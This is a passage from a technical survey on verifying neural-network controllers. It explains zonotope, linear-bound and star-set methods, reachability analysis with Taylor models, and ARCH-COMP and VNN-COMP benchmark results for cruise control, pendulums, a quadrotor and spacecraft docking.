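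The cruise controller's inputs have the same problem. The ego car's speed starts in [30, 30.2] and the speed difference, v_lead − v_ego, in [1.8, 2.2]. Their sum is the lead car's speed, which lies in [32, 32.2], but interval arithmetic gives [31.8, 32.4], which is three times as wide. A five-layer network computes many such sums, and the loop runs the network 50 times.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps these relationships by writing every variable as a linear expression in shared terms e1, e2, and so on, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. For the two cars,

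v_lead = 32.1 + 0.1e1, v_ego = 30.1 + 0.1e2,
v_lead − v_ego = 2 + 0.1e1 − 0.1e2.

When the verifier adds the last two expressions, the e2 terms cancel and leave 32.1 + 0.1e1, which is exactly the lead car's speed. The verifier therefore computes weighted sums exactly, and only the activation functions introduce error.

To pass through a ReLU, the verifier first finds the range [l, h] of its input z. If l ≥ 0 the expression stays the same, and if h ≤ 0 it becomes zero. If the range includes both signs, the ReLU is undecided, and the standard method replaces its output with

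a = λz + μ + μe_new, where λ = h/(h − l) and μ = −λl/2.

The new term e_new represents the error. On a graph of a against z, this formula describes a strip between two parallel lines with slope λ, and the ReLU lies inside the strip.

In the small network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Both ReLUs have l = −2 and h = 2, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2, and

a1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2,
a2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2,
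u = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2.

This puts u in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the interval bound because the e2 terms cancel. The lower bound is looser because the bottom edge of the strip falls below zero when z is negative, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A verifier can run both methods and keep the overlap of the two ranges, [0, 3].

*Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, JuliaReach's published script for this benchmark, uses a zonotope method of this kind called DeepZ. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for closed loops. These also allow products of the shared terms, so they can describe curved sets that an ordinary zonotope could only enclose in a larger set.

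### Linear bounds

Another approach, used by the verifiers DeepPoly and CROWN, gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. For an undecided ReLU, the upper bound is the top side of the triangle from the previous section, a ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l). The lower bound is a ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The verifier then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by that neuron's upper bound, and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower bound. It then writes every z in terms of the previous layer and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function over a box, which reaches its maximum when each input with a positive coefficient is at the upper end of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the lower end.

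For the small network, this gives the same upper bound as the triangle relaxation, u ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. With α = 0 for both neurons, the lower bound is u ≥ 0, so the range is [0, 3].

Each ReLU's bounds depend on its own l and h, so the verifier has to repeat the backward substitution for every layer. In a network with L layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of L²n³ multiplications, compared with Ln² for running the network once. Zonotopes take about as many if most ReLUs are undecided. For the cruise controller, L²n³ is 200,000, which is negligible on a modern computer.

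Linear bounds also work for functions other than ReLU. Li and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as a tool for bounding any calculation built from supported operations, such as sums, products, sines and activation functions. If the plant moves in discrete time steps, an engineer can combine the controller and one time step of the plant in one calculation and bound the next state directly.

### Star sets

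A star set consists of all points

c + s1v1 + s2v2 + … + smvm

whose coefficients s1 to sm satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Here c is the centre and the v's are fixed vectors. A zonotope is the special case in which the only inequalities are −1 ≤ s ≤ 1. General inequalities can cut the set into less symmetrical shapes, so a star can represent any bounded convex region with flat sides.

Verifiers can process an undecided ReLU in two ways. The approximate method adds a coefficient for the output and the three inequalities of the triangle. The exact method cuts the star along z = 0, keeps z where it is positive and replaces it with zero where it is negative, which can double the number of stars at every neuron. Finding l and h exactly requires solving linear programs, which takes much longer than multiplying coefficients.

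On the small network, the approximate method gives [0, 3]. The exact method produces four stars, one for each on-off pattern, which together give the true range [0, 2]. The tools NNV and nnenum use star sets. When a property is false, NNV's exact method can compute the complete set of inputs that violate it, whereas most verifiers return a single counterexample.

| Abstraction | What it keeps | What it loses | Main cost | Range of u |
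|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A range for each neuron | All relationships between neurons | About two runs of the network | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope | Linear relationships through shared terms | The exact shape of each undecided ReLU, including its floor at zero | One new term per undecided ReLU | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds | Two linear functions of the inputs for each neuron | Any tighter bound that would need several functions | A backward pass for each layer | [0, 3] |
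| Approximate star | All the triangle inequalities together | The gap between each triangle and its ReLU | Linear programs for undecided ReLUs | [0, 3] |
| Exact star | Everything | Nothing | Up to twice as many stars per undecided ReLU | [0, 2] |

### The limits of convex relaxation

None of these methods proves the property u ≤ 2.5 without splitting. Zonotopes, linear bounds and approximate stars all give an upper bound of 3 because they use the same upper line, a ≤ z/2 + 1. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a ReLU between z = −2 and z = 2, so no convex relaxation that considers each ReLU's input z alone can give a tighter bound.

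Other researchers had proposed this limit as a natural barrier for convex relaxation. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2020) replied in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* that the limit depends on treating z as a single number. They instead built a relaxation from all the inputs that enter the weighted sum. For inputs that range over a box, the researchers explicitly describe the tightest possible convex relaxation of a neuron.

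This is enough to settle the small example. Since x1 is at most 1, x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2. Since x2 is at least −1, 1 + x2 is never negative. Therefore

a1 = max(0, x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2,

and in the same way a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives u ≤ 2, which is the true maximum, with no splitting at all. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verification algorithms on this idea, one that uses linear programming and a faster one that propagates bounds. For a modest increase in computation, both verified significantly more instances than similar algorithms with the usual relaxation.

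Another way past the triangle is to relax several neurons together. In the small network z1 and z2 cannot both be 2, because |z1| + |z2| is never more than 2. A joint relaxation can use this fact to derive

a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

However, neither method is exact on every network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that, for some ReLU networks, even joint relaxations leave a gap between the computed bound and the true one. The paper calls this limit a "universal convex barrier".

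The same paper gives two ways to close the gap. One adds a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network, which works for joint relaxations but not for those that treat each neuron separately. The other divides the input region into convex pieces, and joint relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones. In practice, the leading verifiers mostly divide the problem into many parts and use bounds that are quick to compute on each.

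### Splitting the input

Smaller regions have tighter bounds for two reasons. The inputs to many ReLUs stay on one side of zero throughout a small region, and the relaxation is exact for those ReLUs. For the rest, the largest gap between the top of the triangle and the ReLU is −hl/(h − l), which shrinks as the range of z narrows. The gap is 1 when z lies in [−2, 2] and 0.5 when z lies in [−1, 1].

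Three boxes are enough to prove u ≤ 2.5 for the small network with ordinary linear bounds:

- If x1 ≤ 0, both z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 1]. Each upper line becomes a ≤ (z + 2)/3, so u ≤ (2x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3.
- If x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0, the first ReLU is always active, and z2 lies in [−1, 1]. Then u ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 2.5.
- If x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 0, the two neurons swap roles and the bound is again 2.5.

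Input splitting works well for controllers with few inputs, such as the cruise controller, which has five. It is impractical for networks that take images with thousands of pixels, because halving each of n inputs once produces 2^n boxes. For such networks, verifiers usually split neurons instead, as in the previous section.

### Optimised slopes and split constraints

The Greek letters in α,β-CROWN refer to two improvements to linear bounds. The first concerns the slope α in the lower bound a ≥ αz. CROWN sets each slope by a simple rule, but any value from 0 to 1 is sound. In the small network, slopes α1 and α2 give

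u ≥ α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2),

and the smallest value of the right-hand side over the square is −2 times the larger slope. If both slopes are 1 the bound is −2, if both are 1/2 it is −1, and if both are 0 it is 0, the true minimum.

α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that engineers use to train networks. The search can stop at any point because every choice along the way gives a valid bound. In this example it cannot improve the upper bound of 3, which does not involve α. In deeper networks the slopes affect upper bounds too, because a neuron with a negative weight enters an upper bound through its own lower bound. As Ladner and colleagues explain, α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds on the hidden layers and the output together.

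The second improvement, β-CROWN, makes better use of neuron splits. Suppose the verifier has split both neurons of the small network and is examining the case where both are active. Then u = z1 + z2 = 2x1, which can be as low as −2 on the square. But the case also assumes z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, which together imply x1 ≥ 0. Ordinary bound propagation ignores these constraints and takes the minimum over the whole square.

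β-CROWN includes it by subtracting a non-negative multiple of each assumption:

u ≥ 2x1 − β1z1 − β2z2, with β1, β2 ≥ 0.

The inequality holds throughout the case because z1 and z2 are not negative there. With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 2x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 0, so the bound rises from −2 to 0. The verifier can search for good values of β with the same gradient method it uses for α. It therefore gets much of the benefit of linear programming without running a linear-programming solver, and graphics processors can do the calculation for many cases at once.

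### How the two families merged

With these additions, abstract interpretation can produce complete proofs, which once required constraint solving. It does so by computing a sound bound on each part and systematically splitting the parts that remain undecided. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026, like those of 2025, combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

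The other tools started differently but have reached similar designs. PyRAT is an abstract interpreter that uses zonotopes, but it also splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for large networks. CORA also uses zonotopes and splits both inputs and neurons. It repeatedly encloses the inputs that could still violate the property, to narrow later steps to them. NNV first looks for a counterexample by simulation, then tries approximate star sets of increasing precision, and uses exact ones if those fail. Vibecheck combines intervals, zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming. α,β-CROWN itself adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities borrowed from integer programming.

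Comparing α,β-CROWN with the baseline tool SuperSimple gives some idea of how much splitting matters. SuperSimple uses the same library of linear bounds, including optimised slopes, but never splits. In the competition's regular track, it proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Some of the difference is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

The distinction between the two families is still useful for describing the parts of a verifier. It is less useful for classifying whole tools.

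### Results for the cruise controller

In a closed loop, the verifier alternates between the network and the plant. It encloses the network's possible commands for the current set of states, then the cars' motion over the next 0.1 seconds (the next section explains how), and repeats both steps 50 times. The four ARCH-COMP tools took the following times to prove the safe-distance property.

| Tool | Abstraction for the network | Time (s) |
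|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 3.176 |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | 2.920 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | 0.492 |
| immrax | Linear bounds combined with intervals | 0.120 |

The differences in time are weak evidence about the abstractions. All four tools ran on the same hardware, but Sasaki and colleagues warn that the efficiency of each tool's programming language also affects the results. CORA also normally searches for violations in random simulations before it attempts a proof.

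The tools also differ in how they connect the network to the plant. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds symbolically with its description of the plant's motion, which preserves the relationship between state and command. For example, if a faster car receives a lower command, the verifier does not have to consider the fastest car together with the highest command.

JuliaReach rewrites the specification as one linear inequality, x_lead − x_ego − 1.4v_ego ≥ 10. It then encloses each computed set in a box and checks that the whole box satisfies the inequality. Using a box discards the relationships between variables at this final step, but the controller has enough margin for the proof to succeed. The script does not need to split the starting intervals. It also verifies a second controller with tanh activations, in 0.42 seconds versus 0.50 for the ReLU version.

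immrax is the fastest, but because it assumes continuous feedback, it proves a slightly different statement. To enclose all trajectories, it follows the lower and upper ends of every state variable as a single trajectory of a larger system. This requires little computation. The assumption of continuous feedback reversed the verdict on the single pendulum, but here all four tools agree, and the generous safety margin makes it unlikely that holding each command for 0.1 seconds would matter. Strictly speaking, however, immrax's proof does not cover the sampled controller.

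### The non-linear cruise benchmark

VNN-COMP 2026 introduced its own benchmark, "adaptive cruise control non-linear", with one network and 50 instances, and an average time limit of about 100 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues had not yet obtained a description of it, so the exact properties to be verified are undocumented. The specifications exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which, unlike the previous version, supports non-linear operations. This and the name suggest that the properties contain non-linear constraints on the inputs or outputs, such as a stopping distance that grows with the square of the speed.

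| Tool | Proved | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and PyRAT found counterexamples to 17, but there are only 50 instances, so the two tools must have given opposite answers on at least one. No tool received a penalty, probably because of the competition's rule for borderline counterexamples. If a counterexample satisfies the output constraints only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the property. The rule allows for small rounding differences between programs that run the same network.

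## Pendulums, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft followed through time

To verify a closed loop over a period of time, most tools compute reachable sets. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in at that time if it starts in an allowed state. The system is safe if none of these sets overlaps the forbidden region. Computing them exactly is rarely practical for a non-linear plant, so tools compute over-approximations. Each over-approximation is computed from the previous one, so small errors can grow until the sets are too large to prove the system safe.

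### One control period at a time

The calculation follows the controller's own cycle:

1. Enclose every command that the network can issue from the current set of states, using the methods of the previous section.
2. Enclose the plant's motion over the next control period, with the command held constant.
3. Take the states at the end of the period as the new current set, and repeat.

The second step must cover the whole sampling period, since a trajectory could enter a forbidden region and leave it before the next sample. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) holds the command u constant by adding it to the state with the equation du/dt = 0. The enclosure can then record which commands go with which states.

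The method is sound because enlarging a set of states never removes any successors. If the current set contains every state the system can be in, the next set contains every state it can be in one period later, and so on for all later periods. For a plant that moves in discrete steps, Li and colleagues use the bounds on each new state as the next input.

### Taylor models

Most tools enclose the plant's motion with Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder, such that f(x) always lies in p(x) + I for x in a given region. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, give the rules for combining two of them:

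(p1, I1) + (p2, I2) = (p1 + p2, I1 + I2),
(p1, I1) × (p2, I2) = (p1p2, Int(p1)I2 + Int(p2)I1 + I1I2).

Here Int(p) is an interval that contains every value of p in the region. Tools also move terms above a chosen degree into the remainder to keep the polynomials short.

Suppose a pendulum's angle is θ = 0.5a radians, where a can be anything from −1 to 1. A Taylor model of degree 3 for its sine is

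sin θ = 0.5a − a³/48 + [−1/3840, 1/3840].

The remainder is about 0.0005 wide. A plain interval for sin θ would be [−0.48, 0.48], which is almost 1 wide and no longer depends on θ.

For the single pendulum in ARCH-COMP, the equations of motion are

dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where ω is the angular velocity and T is the torque that the network commands. One way to solve them is Picard iteration, which inserts a guess into the right-hand sides and integrates to get a better guess. If the first guess is that θ and ω keep their starting values θ0 and ω0, the first round gives

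θ = θ0 + ω0t, ω = ω0 + (2 sin θ0 + 8T)t,

and the second round gives

θ = θ0 + ω0t + (sin θ0 + 4T)t².

After replacing sin θ0 with its Taylor model, the verifier has a polynomial in the starting state, the torque and the time t. To account for the error, it adds a trial remainder and runs another round. If the new remainder fits inside the trial one, the true trajectory lies within the enclosure. Otherwise, the verifier tries a wider remainder or a shorter time step. Because t appears in the polynomial, the result covers every moment of the 0.05-second control period.

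### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, define such a set as all points

c + m1g1 + … + mhgh + β1k1 + … + βqkq.

The centre c and the vectors g and k are fixed. Each m is a product of powers of shared factors α1, α2 and so on, such as α1²α2. Every α and β ranges from −1 to 1. The g terms represent how the state variables depend on each other. The k terms form an ordinary zonotope, which can hold accumulated error.

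For example, a polynomial zonotope can exactly represent the piece of a parabola formed by the points (α, α²). Taylor models similarly use polynomials for the dependencies and intervals for the error.

A polynomial zonotope can pass through one step of the plant without approximation if that step involves only sums and products. Sines, sigmoids and divisions require a polynomial substitute and an error bound. The usual substitute is a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function closely near one point. Xie and Alanwar prove that using Taylor polynomials limits how wide a set the method can handle.

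The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−x) is smooth at every real x but infinite at the complex points x = ±πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for x between −π and π. If a neuron's inputs range more widely, adding terms makes the enclosure worse. Chebyshev polynomials don't have this limit because they are fitted to the whole interval instead of one point.

For a sigmoid layer with inputs from about −5 to 5, the Taylor enclosure had about 10,000 times the area of the true output set, while the Chebyshev enclosure was almost indistinguishable from it. In closed loops, switching from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials turned some "unknown" verdicts into proofs. The switch makes no difference for purely polynomial plants and matters less when the sets are narrow, which is one reason splitting the starting set helps.

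### How errors accumulate

A loop with a single state variable shows how quickly errors can build up. The network computes

u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

and the plant then moves to

x⁺ = x − 0.5u.

The network's output always equals x, so the state halves at each step. If x starts between −1 and 1, the true set of reachable states shrinks from a width of 2 to about 0.002 after ten steps.

Suppose a verifier encloses the set in a box (here just an interval) after each step. If it also uses intervals inside the network, each ReLU's output lies in [0, 1] at the first step, so u lies in [−1, 1], which is the correct range. The error comes in the next calculation, x − 0.5u, because the verifier treats x and u as independent. It allows x = 1 with u = −1 and obtains [−1.5, 1.5]. The computed set grows by half at every step, although the true set shrinks towards zero.

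A zonotope keeps part of the connection. For a current set [−w, w], the ReLU formula from the previous section gives

ReLU(x) = x/2 + w/4 + (w/4)e2,
ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + w/4 + (w/4)e3.

Subtracting gives u = x + (w/4)(e2 − e3), and therefore

x⁺ = x/2 − (w/8)(e2 − e3).

The new set is [−0.75w, 0.75w]. It shrinks, but more slowly than the true one.

Splitting the set at zero removes the remaining error. For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU is active and the second is off, so u = x and x⁺ = x/2 exactly. The other half works the same way. Since each half stays on its own side of zero, one split at the start is enough for all ten steps.

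| Method | Change in width per step | Width after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | × 1.5 | 115.3 |
| Zonotopes | × 0.75 | 0.113 |
| Zonotopes, split at zero | × 0.5 (exact) | 0.00195 |

Splitting the set in half does not help the interval method here. The method computes [−0.5w, w] from [0, w], and the results for the two halves together still cover [−w, w], so the set never shrinks.

With more than one state variable, enclosing the set in a box causes an additional loss of precision called the wrapping effect. In suitable units, a frictionless oscillator rotates the plane of position and velocity. A box around a square that has turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. If a verifier draws a new box after every 45 degrees, its set is 16 times too wide after one full turn, when the true set is back where it started.

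Tools therefore avoid boxing and write later states as polynomials in the starting state. The remainders still grow, and once they dominate, Taylor-model arithmetic is little better than interval arithmetic. A common remedy is shrink wrapping, which replaces the set with a slightly larger one that has no remainder. Le and colleagues describe the simplest version, which rewrites an interval [a, b] as (a + b)/2 + y(b − a)/2, where y is a new variable between −1 and 1. This is a form of boxing and loses some accuracy at first, but later steps can track y symbolically.

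### Joining the network to the plant

The interval calculation above bounded the command exactly, but it failed because it didn't track how the command depends on the state. Tools differ in how they preserve this dependence.

*Verisig* (2018) translates the network into a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with switches between modes, and joins it to the model of the plant so that an existing hybrid-system verifier can analyse the whole loop. This works for sigmoids because they satisfy the differential equation dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ), so the verifier can track a neuron's output as x changes in the same way it tracks a pendulum's angle over time.

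POLAR instead passes Taylor models through the network's layers, so the commands have the same form as the plant's states, a polynomial plus a remainder. *POLAR-Express* (2023) is a later version. CORA also uses one kind of set, the polynomial zonotope, for both the network and the plant.

CROWN-Reach bounds each of the network's commands above and below by linear functions of the state, then inserts these bounds into the Taylor models that the library Flow\* computes for the plant. In the one-variable loop, the suitable linear bounds x − w/2 ≤ u ≤ x + w/2 give the same factor of 0.75 as zonotopes.

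JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it uses zonotopes for the network. This makes it easy to change either half separately, but the tool has to convert between the two representations at every sample, and a conversion can enlarge the set. For one ReLU network that stabilises a cart on a spring, JuliaReach's developers found the error hard to control and had to divide the starting set into 240 boxes, whereas CROWN-Reach needed 12. Many other differences between the tools could contribute to this gap.

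### Splitting the starting set

If a proof fails for the whole starting set, the verifier can split the set, just as it can split a network's input region. Smaller parts make both the polynomial approximations and the bounds on the network more accurate, and a computer can process many parts at once.

The number of parts again grows quickly with the number of variables. The quadrotor benchmark has six uncertain variables, so dividing each into eight would produce 8⁶ = 262,144 boxes. The CROWN-Reach team divided only the three position coordinates into eight pieces each and one velocity into two, for a total of 1,024 boxes. For a simplified car, the JuliaReach team divided the starting set into 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 = 21 boxes. That proof required unusually tight sets because the car reaches its target only at the last moment.

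Developers choose many of these divisions, along with settings such as the polynomial degree, separately for each benchmark. The published running times do not include this work, which an engineer with a new controller may have to repeat.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. Numbers in the table are the seconds each tool took to prove the specification. "False" means the tool found a violation, and a dash means the report lists no result.

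| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cart on a spring, remain | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| Cart on a spring, reach (tanh) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Cart on a spring, reach (sigmoid) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Simplified car | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 proved, 5 false | 3 proved, 5 false | 2 proved, 2 false | – |
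| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | false |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | false | false | false | – |
| Airplane | false | false | false | – |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | conflicting |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 411.6 | 134.9 | unknown | – |
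| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Cart-pole | 227.2 (smaller start) | unknown | – | – |

The immrax results assume continuous feedback. The report gives conflicting immrax results for attitude control, in which a network turns a rigid body in space. Its table lists the verdict as false, but its text says the tool verified the benchmark. The other three tools proved the specification.

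The benchmarks are the same as in 2025, when a fifth tool, NNV, also took part (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The verdicts of the four returning tools have barely changed, so the competition shows little recent progress on the problems that were still open. The main improvement is in speed, especially for JuliaReach, which now needs 14 minutes for the double pendulum instead of 40.

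The double pendulum has two hinged links, with a motor torque on each. Both angles and both angular velocities start between 1 and 1.3. The "less robust" controller must keep all four between −1.7 and 2 for one second. CROWN-Reach proved that it does with 225 boxes and JuliaReach with 72, while CORA stopped without an answer after 5.6 seconds.

The "more robust" controller has a stricter specification, which requires all four variables to stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. It violates this specification within 18 control periods when every variable starts at 1.3. Because the two specifications differ, these results do not show which controller is better.

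The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The quadrotor's three position coordinates and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. During a five-second run, the controller must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds to process its 1,024 boxes.

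JuliaReach was not precise enough to prove the full benchmark, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. It succeeded when each of the six starting ranges was narrowed to a hundredth of its original width, from −0.004 to 0.004, which left a trillionth of the starting set's original volume. CORA may have done better because its curved sets suit the products of sines and cosines in the quadrotor's equations, but the competition did not test this explanation.

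In the cart-pole benchmark, a cart moves along a rail to balance a pole. Between 8 and 10 seconds after the start, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must stay within 0.001 of zero. The network issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, so a proof must cover 500 control periods, compared with 50 for the quadrotor.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high control frequency is why most tools fail. If the computed set widened by 1% relative to the true set in each period, it would be 1.6 times as wide as the true set after 50 periods and about 145 times as wide after 500. CORA produced a proof only after every starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

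**The docking spacecraft.** No tool proved the docking benchmark as stated. A small spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 metres from another along each of two axes, with a velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s along each. For 40 seconds it must satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

The plant's equations are linear, and the network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, which is the only non-linear one in the competition. Non-linearity can't be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach proved the same specification after halving the range of starting velocities.

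A very small safety margin probably contributes. At the nearest starting corner, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396 m/s. An over-approximation that adds 0.01 m/s to that speed would exceed the limit. With the smaller velocities, the starting speed is at most 0.198 m/s, which is below the limit at any distance. CORA had the additional problem that its computed set "explodes over time", although its simulations appeared stable.

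The benchmark networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The collision avoidance networks have the most outputs, nine, but together these determine a single input to the plant. Tools can verify some much larger networks in open loop. In a closed loop, the tool has to analyse the network again in every control period and for every part of the starting set, and the plant adds its own errors each time.

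### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Another approach is to change the controller instead of the verifier. The navigation benchmark tests this with two networks for the wheeled robot from the introduction. They have the same size, task and specification. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to what happens at individual states. The other used set-based training, which represents uncertainty about each state as a set and updates the weights using the whole set. This can make the network less sensitive to small differences in its input.

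The second network was much easier to verify. CORA's time fell from 411.6 to 2.3 seconds, and it no longer had to split the starting set recursively. CROWN-Reach's time fell from 134.9 to 22.5 seconds, and its number of boxes fell from 640 to 25. JuliaReach proved the second network safe in 7.6 seconds but could not verify the first.

Researchers who develop CORA created the training method, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also gained from it, so a particular fit with CORA is unlikely to be the only reason for the gains. The evidence is still limited to one pair of networks on one task. The competition also did not compare how well the two networks drive, so its results don't show whether the network that is easier to verify drives worse.

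### Controllers with memory

All the controllers described so far compute their command from the current state alone. A recurrent network also keeps an internal state from one step to the next, so its command depends on earlier inputs. A verifier has to track this internal state as well as the plant's state.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this with hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with extra terms that must equal −1 or 1 and linear equations that link the terms. A two-valued term can represent whether a ReLU is on or off, so the method can compute reachable sets exactly. Each undecided ReLU adds one two-valued term, four ordinary terms and three equations. The number of undecided ReLUs grows with the number of time steps, so the sets become computationally demanding.

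To limit computation, the method lets the user cap the number of two-valued terms. It ranks undecided ReLUs by the area of their triangle relaxation, which is −lh/2 for an input range from l to h. The ReLUs with the largest areas keep their exact form, and the rest use the triangle. Zhang and Xu tested this on a recurrent network with ten hidden neurons that imitates a simple moving mass under model predictive control. As the cap increased, the computed set after five steps became smaller.

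The method stores pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to. In the one-variable loop above, the pairs after two steps are (x, x/4). Restricting the first member to a starting set gives the states reachable from that set, and restricting the second to an outcome gives the starting states that lead to it. For example, the loop must start above 0.8 to end above 0.2. An engineer can use this backward calculation to find every starting state that leads to failure. However, Zhang and Xu also represent the plant by a recurrent network, so a proof applies to the real plant only as far as that network describes it accurately.

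### Controllers that optimise as they run

Le and colleagues consider non-neural controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every sample, like the model predictive controllers that many networks learn to imitate. These controllers use gradient descent to improve a planned sequence of commands in small steps. The verifier treats each step as one step of a digital system inside the physical one. The combined state contains the plant's variables and all the planned commands.

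This makes the calculation much longer. The controller for a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane takes five gradient steps at each sample, so five seconds at ten samples per second involve 250 steps. The cart-pole controller takes eight steps per sample, or 400 in total. One component of the cart-pole's gradient is a fraction with 31,158 terms in its numerator and 486 in its denominator.

The researchers adapted shrink wrapping to treat the physical and digital variables separately. Without this change, the computed sets became too large for verification. Even with it, the quadcopter took 4,237 seconds on one processor core and the cart-pole took 19,570 seconds, or about five and a half hours. The starting sets were tiny. The quadcopter's two position coordinates each varied by 0.00002 metres, the cart's position varied by 0.0001 metres, and every other variable was fixed.

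By comparison, CORA took 33 seconds to verify a neural network that flies a 12-variable quadrotor from starting ranges 0.8 wide. The plants, specifications and computers differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small network can be easier to verify than the optimising controller it replaces, as well as faster to run.

### What algorithms can decide

The difficulties described so far concern precision and computing time. Verification over an unlimited period also has a theoretical limit because, as the introduction explained, no algorithm can decide for every closed loop whether it ever reaches a target region. Schilling and Zimmermann show that this remains true even if the network has only integer weights and the starting set is a single state.

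The construction also works with one wide hidden layer instead of the original six. The wide layer places the six layers side by side, and the feedback loop passes each layer's results to the next. Seven trips around the loop then replace one pass through the deeper network.

Schilling and Zimmermann prove that the problem is semi-decidable for plants that certain automata can describe. An algorithm can always confirm that the system reaches the target if it does, but may run forever if it does not. One such plant switches between a finite number of linear rules, which is enough to model some forms of adaptive cruise control.

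The algorithm checks whether any starting state reaches the target in one step, then in two, and so on. Each check always finishes, because a ReLU network and this kind of plant both turn a region with flat sides into a finite number of such regions. Safety over a fixed number of steps is therefore decidable for these systems, although the number of regions can grow exponentially.

ReLU networks have this property because they are piecewise linear. Even the open-loop question is harder for sigmoid networks. *Verisig* proves that it is decidable for networks with one hidden layer, but for deeper networks the proof depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory about exponentials.

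A step-by-step search can run forever even on an obviously safe system. Starting from x = 1, the one-variable loop passes through 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without reaching zero, so an algorithm that checks each step for x ≤ 0 never finishes.

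## Collision avoidance verified over a whole encounter

A collision avoidance system issues a new advisory every second, and each advisory changes the situation in which the next one is issued. The ten ACAS Xu properties each cover only one advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call them sanity checks that do not guarantee safety over time. A proof about a whole encounter must also include the aircraft's motion, the pilot's response and the switching between networks.

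### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a research system, loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X, that tells a pilot to climb or descend. ARCH-COMP uses a version with four state variables:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft, in feet
- v, the own aircraft's climb rate, in feet per second
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, in seconds
- the previous advisory

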